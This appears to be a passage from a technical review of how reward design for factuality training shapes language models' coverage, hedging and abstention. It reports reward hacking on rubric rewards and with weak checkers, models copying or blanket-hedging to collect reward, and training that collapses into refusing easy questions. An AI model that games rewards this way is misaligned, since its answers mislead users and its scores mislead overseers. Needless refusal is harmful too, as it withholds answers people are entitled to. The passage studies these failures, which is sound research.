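In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter rule and found a clear loss of content. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Half of the 4,000 training requests came with a document, and the rest were open requests from WildChat.

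Their judge labels every factual sentence as supported, unsupported or contradictory. *G* is 1 if all of them are supported and 0 otherwise. Unlike in Binary RAR, a single sentence that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts reduces the answer's *G* to 0. For open requests, the judge may also rely on general world knowledge.

Each question also has a rubric with required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list, and a third model merges the two into one list of at most 25 points. If an answer covers *i* of *n* required points and *j* of *m* optional ones, its coverage is

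*C* = 0.8*i*/*n* if any required point is missing

*C* = 0.8 + 0.2*j*/*m* if all required points are present

Suppose the chemist's rubric has five required and five optional points. An answer that covers everything except the element, which is a required point, scores 0.64. An answer that covers only the required points scores 0.80, because optional points count only if the answer covers every required one.

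The researchers compared five rewards. In the formulas, *F* is the number of supported sentences, and *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's.

- Support only: *G*
- Support, detail and relevance: *G* + 0.1 log(1 + *F*) + 0.1*B*
- Support and coverage: 0.5*G* + 0.5*C*
- Mixed: 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*B*
- Coverage only: *C*

The second reward adapts the one from Meta. Comparing it with the third shows why a rubric can have more influence than a count. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and a 50% chance that all are supported. Under the second reward, ignoring *B*, adding an eleventh sentence raises the expected reward only if the model is at least 98% sure the sentence is supported. Under the third, if the sentence covers one of eight required points and the judge credits it even when it is unsupported, the model needs to be only 80% sure. That threshold falls to 50%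 if the original ten sentences have only a 20% chance of all being supported, so this reward also becomes less strict as answers get worse.

The table shows averages over four sets of questions. "Fully supported" is the share of answers with *G* = 1, and "sentences" is the number of factual sentences per answer.

| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: sentences | DeepSeek: fully supported | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: sentences |
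|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

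The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers for Qwen and more than doubled it for the DeepSeek model, but both models covered less of the rubric. These runs already included a penalty for answers too short to judge, which the researchers added after answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in earlier runs with the DeepSeek model.

The DeepSeek rows for the first two rewards may be swapped. Averaging the paper's results for each question set gives a coverage of 0.223 for support only and 0.163 for the version with detail and relevance. In either case, coverage fell well below the original 0.364.

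The all-or-nothing rule cannot explain most of the Qwen model's average loss of coverage. About 70% of that loss comes from biographies the model had to write from memory, where coverage fell from 0.39 to about 0.05 or less under every reward, including the one for coverage alone. The clearest loss that the rule could explain is on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a document. Coverage there fell from 0.60 to 0.43, and answers shrank from 9.5 factual sentences to 4.6. The DeepSeek model's coverage fell on all four sets.

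Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. Both models covered more, but far fewer of their answers were fully supported. The answers were also about twice as long, so each had more chances to include an unsupported sentence. On FACTS Grounding, Qwen's answers had about 28 factual sentences after this training, and 25% of the answers were fully supported. If errors were independent, about 95% of sentences would be supported, compared with 92% before training, 96% under support only and 97% under the mixed reward. This crude estimate suggests that length explains much of the drop in fully supported answers. Wang and colleagues also report that support for individual claims changed much less during training than the other measures.

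The mixed reward improved both support and coverage for both models, as well as their results on two kinds of task outside the training data. On CL-bench, which scores answers with checklists, Qwen rose from 0.126 to 0.136 and the DeepSeek model from 0.064 to 0.095. In creative writing, Qwen's win rate rose from 0.208 to 0.292 and the DeepSeek model's from 0.046 to 0.058. With the reward for support only, Qwen had fallen to 0.090 on CL-bench and 0.108 in creative writing.

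Only the mixed reward improved all four measures for both models, but it was not best at everything. Qwen did better on CL-bench (0.159) and in creative writing (0.376) when rewarded for coverage alone. Rewarding the DeepSeek model for support and coverage, without the relevance term, produced far more answers that were fully supported than the mixed reward did, with almost the same coverage. That model kept almost all of its gain in support when half the reward went to coverage, so the trade-off between support and coverage is not fixed.

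### Why the studies disagree about lost content

Binary RAR kept nearly all the correct claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies, but the all-or-nothing reward used by Wang and colleagues reduced coverage. No experiment has isolated why the results differ, so the following explanations are conjecture.

One likely reason is the treatment of claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Most of the unsupported claims in Song and colleagues' hand-labelled sample were of this kind. Binary RAR would let such claims pass, so a model can keep a true but obscure fact even if the stored pages omit it. Under the stricter rule, including that fact could lose the model its whole reward. But Binary RAR also lets an invented detail pass if no page contradicts it.

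The strength of the KL penalty may matter too. Binary RAR itself produced short, uninformative answers when this penalty was weak. Wang and colleagues list no KL setting among their training details, so the comparison is difficult. Their length penalty applies only to very short answers, so a model can still leave out half of what it would have said.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also count correct claims, whichever facts they state, while the other study measures coverage of the facts on a rubric. If the chemist's biography replaced the element with her birthplace, its count would stay the same, but its coverage would fall if the rubric included the element and not the birthplace. This difference can't fully explain the studies' different results, because on FACTS Grounding the Qwen answers lost about half their factual sentences as well as coverage. But on LongFact, Qwen's average coverage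 hardly changed, so the two studies may disagree less about open questions than it appears from their headline figures.

Training data is another possible cause. Half of the requests used by Wang and colleagues came with a document, and the safest response to such a request may be to restate a few passages briefly. The Binary RAR requests were open questions for which the researchers had found at least three web pages. The starting models also differed. Before training, Qwen3-8B made more than twice as many incorrect claims as correct ones in its biographies, so it could drop many claims without losing correct ones.

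### When coverage is the only reward

Coverage rewards can also fail. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to satisfy medical and scientific rubrics. They then had three leading models compare the trained model with the original, once with the rubric and once without it.

After medical training with an accurate checker, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't use it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

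The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their total weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewards correctness or the absence of something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model satisfied more of the items that reward inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that reward correctness or absence (49.6%, down from 51.6%). They describe this evidence as correlational.

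The problem was worse with a weak checker. When GPT-4o mini judged the medical rubrics during training, the three reference models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited items at first and 65% by the end. With the more accurate checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o mini often accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, or that mentioned the topic without making the required point.

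Ryu and colleagues found that adding precision to the reward reverses much of this harm. On their medical test set, the ordinary coverage reward raised rubric coverage from 22.6% to 35.7%, but it made answers almost four times as long, and those answers won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original model's answers. The 10.6% in the paper's abstract is for a stronger method that adds rubric items during training. When the reward combined coverage and precision, the win rate recovered, coverage was still 32.5%, and answers were only about 1.5 times as long as the original model's.

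To decide which sentences are necessary, they give each rubric point one unit of credit and divide it among the sentences that address it. If three sentences name the chemist's element, each gets a third of the credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by a language model, and it counts towards precision only if it is also correct. Repeating a point therefore lowers precision even when every sentence is true.

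The researchers combine precision and coverage with a harmonic mean. When they used a simple average instead, precision rose slightly but coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for missing content.

A rubric total has the same weakness as claim precision, because easy points can make up for a missing critical one. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on rubric totals was told only that a baby had a fever. It wrote more than 10,000 characters and still failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

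The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the points on a rubric into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every point in that group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. *Appropriateness* is the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

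| How the rubric points combine | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups with the original wording, all points required | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Every alternative did better than the weighted sum, including two that allow partial credit, so the benefit seems to come from judging related points together rather than from strictness itself. When all the points formed a single all-or-nothing group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers. Critics of all-or-nothing rewards would expect this loss of learning signal, and it may explain the slightly lower coverage.

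None of the trained models in the table matched the untrained one on appropriateness. Length doesn't explain the loss, since a limit that made answers 42% shorter raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. A KL penalty of 0.04 brought appropriateness back towards the original level, but only because the model stopped learning. This matters for interpreting the Binary RAR result, because a stronger KL penalty can preserve good answers without making the reward any better.

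### A checklist from the model's own knowledge

A rubric written by a stronger model may require facts that the model in training hasn't learned, and so reward guessing. KLCF (Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework), a method from Li and colleagues, reduces this risk by building each checklist from correct facts in answers sampled from the original model. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the checklists averaged 11 facts, selected from about 38 supported claims per question.

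During training, a checker labels each fact on the list as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing. The reward has three main parts:

- *Recall* is the number of consistent facts divided by all facts on the list.
- *Checklist precision* is the number of consistent facts divided by the consistent and contradicted ones.
- *Truthfulness* is the average score, between 0 and 1, that a separate model gives to all claims in the answer, including those not on the list.

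The researchers trained the truthfulness model on claims that the original model had made and that Wikipedia supported or refuted. The truthfulness model doesn't look anything up during training, and it classified about 83% of claims correctly in a balanced test. Truthfulness has half of the total weight, and the other two parts have a quarter each.

Suppose an answer correctly states seven of the 11 facts on the checklist and omits the rest. Attempting an eighth adds 0.023 to the reward if correct and subtracts 0.031 if it contradicts the checklist. Leaving truthfulness aside, the attempt raises the expected reward when the model's confidence is above about 0.58. The reward therefore encourages the model to include facts it will probably get right, but not to guess wildly.

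The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model. LongWiki's questions are based on Wikipedia pages. Recall here means progress towards 32 supported claims on LongWiki and 64 on LongFact, not coverage of the checklist. The win rate compares answers with those of the original model.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki: recall | LongWiki: precision | LongFact: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: win rate |
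|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.69 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 36.8% |
| All three parts | 61.2% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 94.6% |

The reward for truthfulness alone, which has the same form as claim precision, gave the highest precision. It cut recall on LongWiki by almost half but raised it slightly on LongFact, so even with this reward, the loss of detail depended on the questions. The full reward raised both recall and precision on both sets. The win rates look less impressive because the comparison was with a model that had no instruction training and received ten example answers in its prompt.

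Li and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs. Instead, they added a small reward for general answer quality and a penalty that begins at 850 tokens (word pieces) and grows with length. Answers can therefore stay informative without a KL penalty, although the added terms make it harder to attribute this to the checklist alone.

Another comparison raises doubts about how much the checklist itself contributes. Using a different 14-billion-parameter model, already trained to follow instructions and reason, the researchers compared KLCF with FActScore plus a reward for the number of claims. KLCF had a higher F1@K on LongWiki (0.651 against 0.610), but the scores were almost equal on LongFact (0.692 against 0.685) and on the difficult Factory questions (0.242 against 0.247). Judges preferred KLCF's answers somewhat more often, with win rates of 79.3% against 70.3% on LongFact and 66.5% against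 61.5% on Factory. F1@K gives every supported claim the same credit, so it doesn't measure whether the checklist led the model to include more important facts.

The checklist has a clearer advantage in speed. Computing the KLCF reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. The checklist also took about 20 hours to prepare, but later runs can reuse that work.

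## Hedged, vague and withheld claims

A model that is unsure of a fact can avoid an "unsupported" verdict by expressing doubt, saying something less specific, leaving the fact out, or declining to answer. These options give the reader different amounts of information, but how scoring pipelines treat them often has little to do with that difference.

Suppose one of the six false claims in the chemist's biography is that she discovered her element in 1925, when the correct year is 1924. The table shows the scores if the model changes only this claim, except in the last row, where it declines to write the biography. The last column shows whether the wording would fail a checker that, like Binary RAR's, looks only for contradictions.

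| Form | Text | Claim precision | F1@64 | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | "She discovered it in 1925." | 0.800 | 0.511 | yes |
| Doubt | "She probably discovered it in 1925." | 0.800 to 0.833 | 0.511 to 0.532 | depends on the checker |
| Less specific | "She discovered it in the 1920s." | 0.833 | 0.532 | no |
| Left out | (nothing) | 0.828 | 0.516 | no |
| Declined | "I don't know enough about her to write a biography." | undefined | 0 | no |

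The hedged version can get a range of scores, depending on how the extractor handles "probably". If the extractor strips the word, the claim is still false. If it drops the sentence as uncheckable, the score is the same as if the claim had been left out. If it keeps the word and the checker accepts the cautious wording, the claim counts as supported.

An answer that says "the 1920s" instead of 1924 gets full credit, although it is less informative. Measuring recall against a reference list that includes the year would penalize the vagueness, since "the 1920s" neither states nor implies 1924. But the vague answer would then get no more credit for the date than an answer that left it out.

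### When a hedge informs the reader

Suppose again that 20 of the biography's claims each have a 0.90 chance of being true, the other ten each have a 0.60 chance, and the model's estimates match these probabilities. On average, the ten doubtful claims contain four of the biography's six errors. If the model writes "probably" before only those ten, a reader with little time knows what to check first. If it writes "probably" before all 30, the reader learns only that some of the biography may be wrong.

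If a pipeline drops hedged sentences or accepts them as true, a model gains by hedging anything it might get wrong, and readers soon can't use its hedges to judge how uncertain a claim is. But a rule that penalizes every hedge rewards a model for stating its guesses as facts.

Both versions of the biography contain the same claims. If the checker judges the claims without their hedges, S and T are the same too, and no score built from these counts can tell the versions apart. The score also needs the confidence *c* that the model expressed in each claim. One option is the Brier score, which averages

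(*Y* − *c*)²

over the claims, where *Y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. If the selective hedges express confidences of 0.90 and 0.60, the expected score is 0.14. Hedging everything at 0.80 gives 0.16, and stating everything with full confidence gives 0.20.

*Calibration* in the strict sense means that, of the claims a model makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are true. Hedging every claim at 0.80 passes this test, because 80% of the claims are true. Researchers therefore also measure whether true claims get higher confidence than false ones. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is about 0.71 for the selective hedges and 0.50 for the blanket hedge. The AUC depends only on how the claims are ranked, so replacing confidences of 0.90 and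 0.60 with 0.99 and 0.95 would leave it at 0.71. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates true claims from false ones.

For a long answer, the evaluator first needs a confidence for every claim. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, show the model a list of its own claims and ask how confident it is in each, as a number. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, also sample five more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim. Hedges such as "probably" are harder to convert into numbers because readers disagree about what probability they stand for. Even with a confidence for every claim, a well-calibrated model will look overconfident if the checker rejects true but obscure claims for lack of evidence.

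### Evidence for each form

The clearest evidence is about models declining to answer short questions. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the full reward because it contradicts nothing. Chen, Asai and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's short factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

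The abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers, which fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. Abstaining equally often but at random would have reduced correct answers by about ten percentage points. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not made the model less able to answer correctly. When it was allowed to abstain, most of the answers it did give were still wrong.

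Rewarding supported sentences in longer answers can make a model refuse more or less often. In the ASQA runs by Pham and colleagues, the refusal rate rose from 6.1% to 14.7% with a KL penalty and to 64.5% with a copy penalty. It fell to zero with neither penalty, presumably because copying was an easier way to earn the reward than refusing.

The best evidence on claims that a model leaves out is the Binary RAR result on biographies, where the model dropped more than half of its claims but hardly any correct ones.

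Evidence on lost specificity is less direct. In the same runs, the share of vacuous sentences rose under each penalty, most under the copy penalty. But this measure counts only sentences that the checker accepts from the question alone, so a vague sentence like "She discovered it in the 1920s" would be missed. Chen, Asai and colleagues say that training on VeriScore led to more general statements, but they support this with examples, not a measurement.

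They also report that models trained with Binary RAR acknowledge uncertainty about particular facts in long answers. But their main results count claims and abstentions, and Pham and colleagues track copying, vacuous sentences, refusals and length. Neither set of figures shows how often the models hedged before and after training, or whether the claims they hedged were the doubtful ones.

### Sorting facts before answering

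*Calibration-aware generation*, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, teaches a model to judge its material before it commits to an answer. It applies to models that write out their reasoning first. The training examples come from a four-step process:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. A step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
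3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer using the reliable steps. It softens or omits whatever depends on the unreliable ones and adds nothing new.
4. The model learns by supervised fine-tuning to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer.

In a sample of 1,000 training examples, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. Smaller models then go through a second stage, in which they write their own answers and learn to match the word-by-word predictions of a larger model trained the same way.

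The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of prompts. Recall is progress towards K supported claims.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| Learning to abstain | 32.5% | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore with detail and relevance | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8% |
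| Calibration-aware, first stage | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1% |
| Calibration-aware, both stages | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6% |

The first stage raised precision by more than ten points but lowered recall by about six, and the second stage recovered over half of the lost recall. Learning to abstain scored poorly partly because F1@K gives every refusal a zero, whether or not it was justified.

The answers may have lost more content than the recall figures show. Answers from Qwen3-8B became 63% shorter, and an answer with twice K supported claims could lose half of them without any change in recall. VeriScore also supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, so some of the gain may come from fitting VeriScore's judgments.

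Another experiment suggests that the labels influence the answer. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. The study also reports better calibration, but it measures this with the AUC, so the result shows that the model ranks its reasoning steps better, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The labels appear in the reasoning, not the answer, so a user who sees only the answer cannot tell which of the remaining claims were close calls.

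### Removing claims until a target is met

*Conformal factuality*, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced, leaves the model unchanged and deletes doubtful claims from its finished answers. The user chooses an acceptable error rate *α*, and the method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, every remaining claim is supported.

The threshold for deleting claims comes from *n* example answers whose claims people have already checked. For each example, the method finds the highest confidence that any unsupported claim received, since deleting everything up to that level would leave only supported claims. It sorts these *n* values from lowest to highest and uses the value in position

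*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new answer, it keeps only the claims above that threshold.

With 30 examples and *α* = 0.20, *k* is 25. If the new question comes from the same source as the examples, its answer's value is equally likely to have any rank among the 31 values, so it has a 25/31 chance, or about 81%, of being no higher than the 25th example value. With *α* = 0.05, *k* is 30, so the threshold is the highest example value. A single false claim made with great confidence in one example can then make the method delete most of every later answer.

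The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the method can do worse on some topics as long as it does better on others. It also doesn't require the method to keep any minimum amount of text, so an answer with no claims left counts as a success, just as an empty answer passes an all-or-nothing score.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of unsupported claims. Removing about half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without unsupported claims by about 15 points. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his birth date and supposed award nominations but kept his profession, newspaper and teaching.

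Stricter targets can remove much more. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports these results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence.

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 90.3% | 76.6% |
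| 90% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 91.0% | 85.2% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 88.5% |

Multiplying the first and last columns of percentages gives the share of questions for which the user gets a non-empty answer without unsupported claims. That share is about 62% at the 80% target, 52% at the 90% target and 19% at the 95% target. The 95% setting meets its target mainly by returning empty answers. The claims it keeps are also slightly less likely to be supported than those kept at the 80% target, so the confidence score must have ranked some unsupported claims near the top.

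The problem persists with a newer model. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, both of which decided when to search for more evidence. With a 95% target, the filter kept between 11% and 43% of the claims, depending on the model and dataset, and left at least one claim in between 17% and 60% of answers. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, 65.3% of answers were fully supported before filtering. After filtering, only 17.2% of answers had any claims left, and 89.1% of those were fully supported, so a user would get a fully supported answer to about 15% of the questions.

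Conformal filtering might not have to delete as much as it did in these results. Rehman and Yeh rank claims by their similarity to the retrieved passages, and a claim with a wrong date can still closely resemble a passage. A ranking that separates true from false claims better would keep more text at the same target. They also had only 60 questions per dataset and used half of them to set the threshold. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes reporting the share of non-empty answers and calculating factuality only over those, which would at least show how often filtering removes the whole answer.

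### Saying less instead of nothing

If a model has low confidence in the year but high confidence in the decade, deleting the claim loses the decade too. Goren and colleagues propose replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones. The model writes increasingly general versions of each doubtful claim, ending with an empty one, and gives each version a confidence. The method picks the most specific version whose confidence is above a chosen threshold, and the model combines the selected versions into a new text. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) similarly rewrites uncertain claims in less precise language, and reports a trade-off between factuality and specificity on short questions.

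To measure what a claim says, Goren and colleagues count how many things of the same kind it could describe. If *N* is the number of people in the database Wikidata and *n* is the number who fit the claim, its information is

*I* = 1 − log *n* / log *N*

Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while a claim that is true of everyone scores 0. Dividing the new text's total score by the original's gives the share of information retained.

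The researchers compared their method with deleting doubtful claims across five models. They plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information retained and measured the area under the curve. Their method reduced this area by an average of 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for LongFact. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2's biographies. Human and AI judges generally preferred the rewritten answers to the originals, though the strength of that preference varied by model.

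Researchers could also apply the information measure before and after training on claim scores to see whether the training makes a model vaguer. However, the measure does not capture importance. If the chemist were the only person in the database who grew up on her street, a claim about the street would get the maximum score of 1, and naming her element could not score higher.

### Gates against evasive answers

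A simpler defence is to check whether an answer addresses the request before giving it any credit for accuracy, as FACTS Grounding does. This check stops a refusal or an empty answer from getting a perfect all-or-nothing score.

A gate also treats a justified refusal like a false answer. If both score 0 and an error-free answer scores 1, the model gets the best expected score by always answering, however small its chance of being right. The gate also misses most lost detail. The biography with "the 1920s" still addresses the request, and one that omits most of the chemist's career might too.

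An alternative is to give abstention a value of its own. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for "I don't know". Answering pays if

*p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*

or *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows what the models learned.

| Reward *a* | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B: correct | Granite-3.3-2B: abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct | Qwen-3-4B: abstained |
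|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

The same reward can affect models differently. At *a* = 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell to 10.3% while it still answered most questions, whereas Granite stopped answering altogether. The test had only about 100 questions, but the difference is large.

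The result also depends on how often the model abstains before training. On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and with *a* = −0.25 it never learned to, because there were hardly any abstentions to reward. When the researchers first trained it on examples of abstention, it declined to answer 96% of the questions at *a* = 0.

### When abstention takes over training

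Che and colleagues explain how a penalty for errors can lead to such silence even on questions a model can answer. They treat the decision to answer as a switch. Its setting *v* determines the probability of answering, *σ*, which approaches 0 as *v* falls. If an answer has probability *q* of being correct, a wrong one costs L points and the KL penalty has strength *β*, training moves *v* in proportion to

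*σ*(1 − *σ*) × [(1 + L)*q* − L − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)]

where *v*₀ is the original setting. The first part of the bracket is the expected reward for answering, and the last part is the pull back towards the original model. The factor in front multiplies both, and it is only about 0.001 when the model answers one time in a thousand, so both forces nearly vanish.

Three conditions together produce the collapse in their analysis. Answering every question must lose points on average, the model must be able to choose abstaining as a separate action, and its decisions on different questions must depend on shared parameters. Because of the shared parameters, penalties on hard questions also make the model less willing to answer easy ones.

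Jha and colleagues' results fit the first condition, although they did not design their experiment to test it. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the medical questions correctly, so answering every question would have given it an average reward of about −0.06. That is less than the reward for abstaining at *a* = 0 and *a* = 0.3, the two settings where abstention came to dominate. Qwen's average would have been 0.35, which is more than the reward for abstaining in any of the four settings.

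Che and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard short questions. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that the penalties on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones.

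Collapse is not always permanent. A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps and stayed nearly silent for about 6,000, but then recovered on most of the easy questions, though few developers would wait that long. Earlier projects had penalized errors without causing runaway refusal. Che and colleagues attribute this to the training data, on which answering everything probably did not lose points overall.

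Their remedy is to require an answer and a confidence *c* to every question during training, and to let the model abstain only once it is in use, when *c* falls below a chosen threshold. The reward adds a Brier term to a bonus *b* for a correct answer:

*R* = *bY* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

The bonus is needed to make an honest attempt score higher than a deliberate error. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly with zero confidence scores 1. With *b* = 2, the honest attempt scores 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still scores 1. In the experiments, the smaller model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model finished at 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy.

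These runs used short questions. The researchers read the model's confidence from its internal state with a small added component, so they didn't test whether the model can express that confidence in words. In a long answer, the model also chooses which claims to make. An obvious truth stated with full confidence earns the maximum reward of 3, so averaging the reward over claims would favour trivial statements, as claim precision does.
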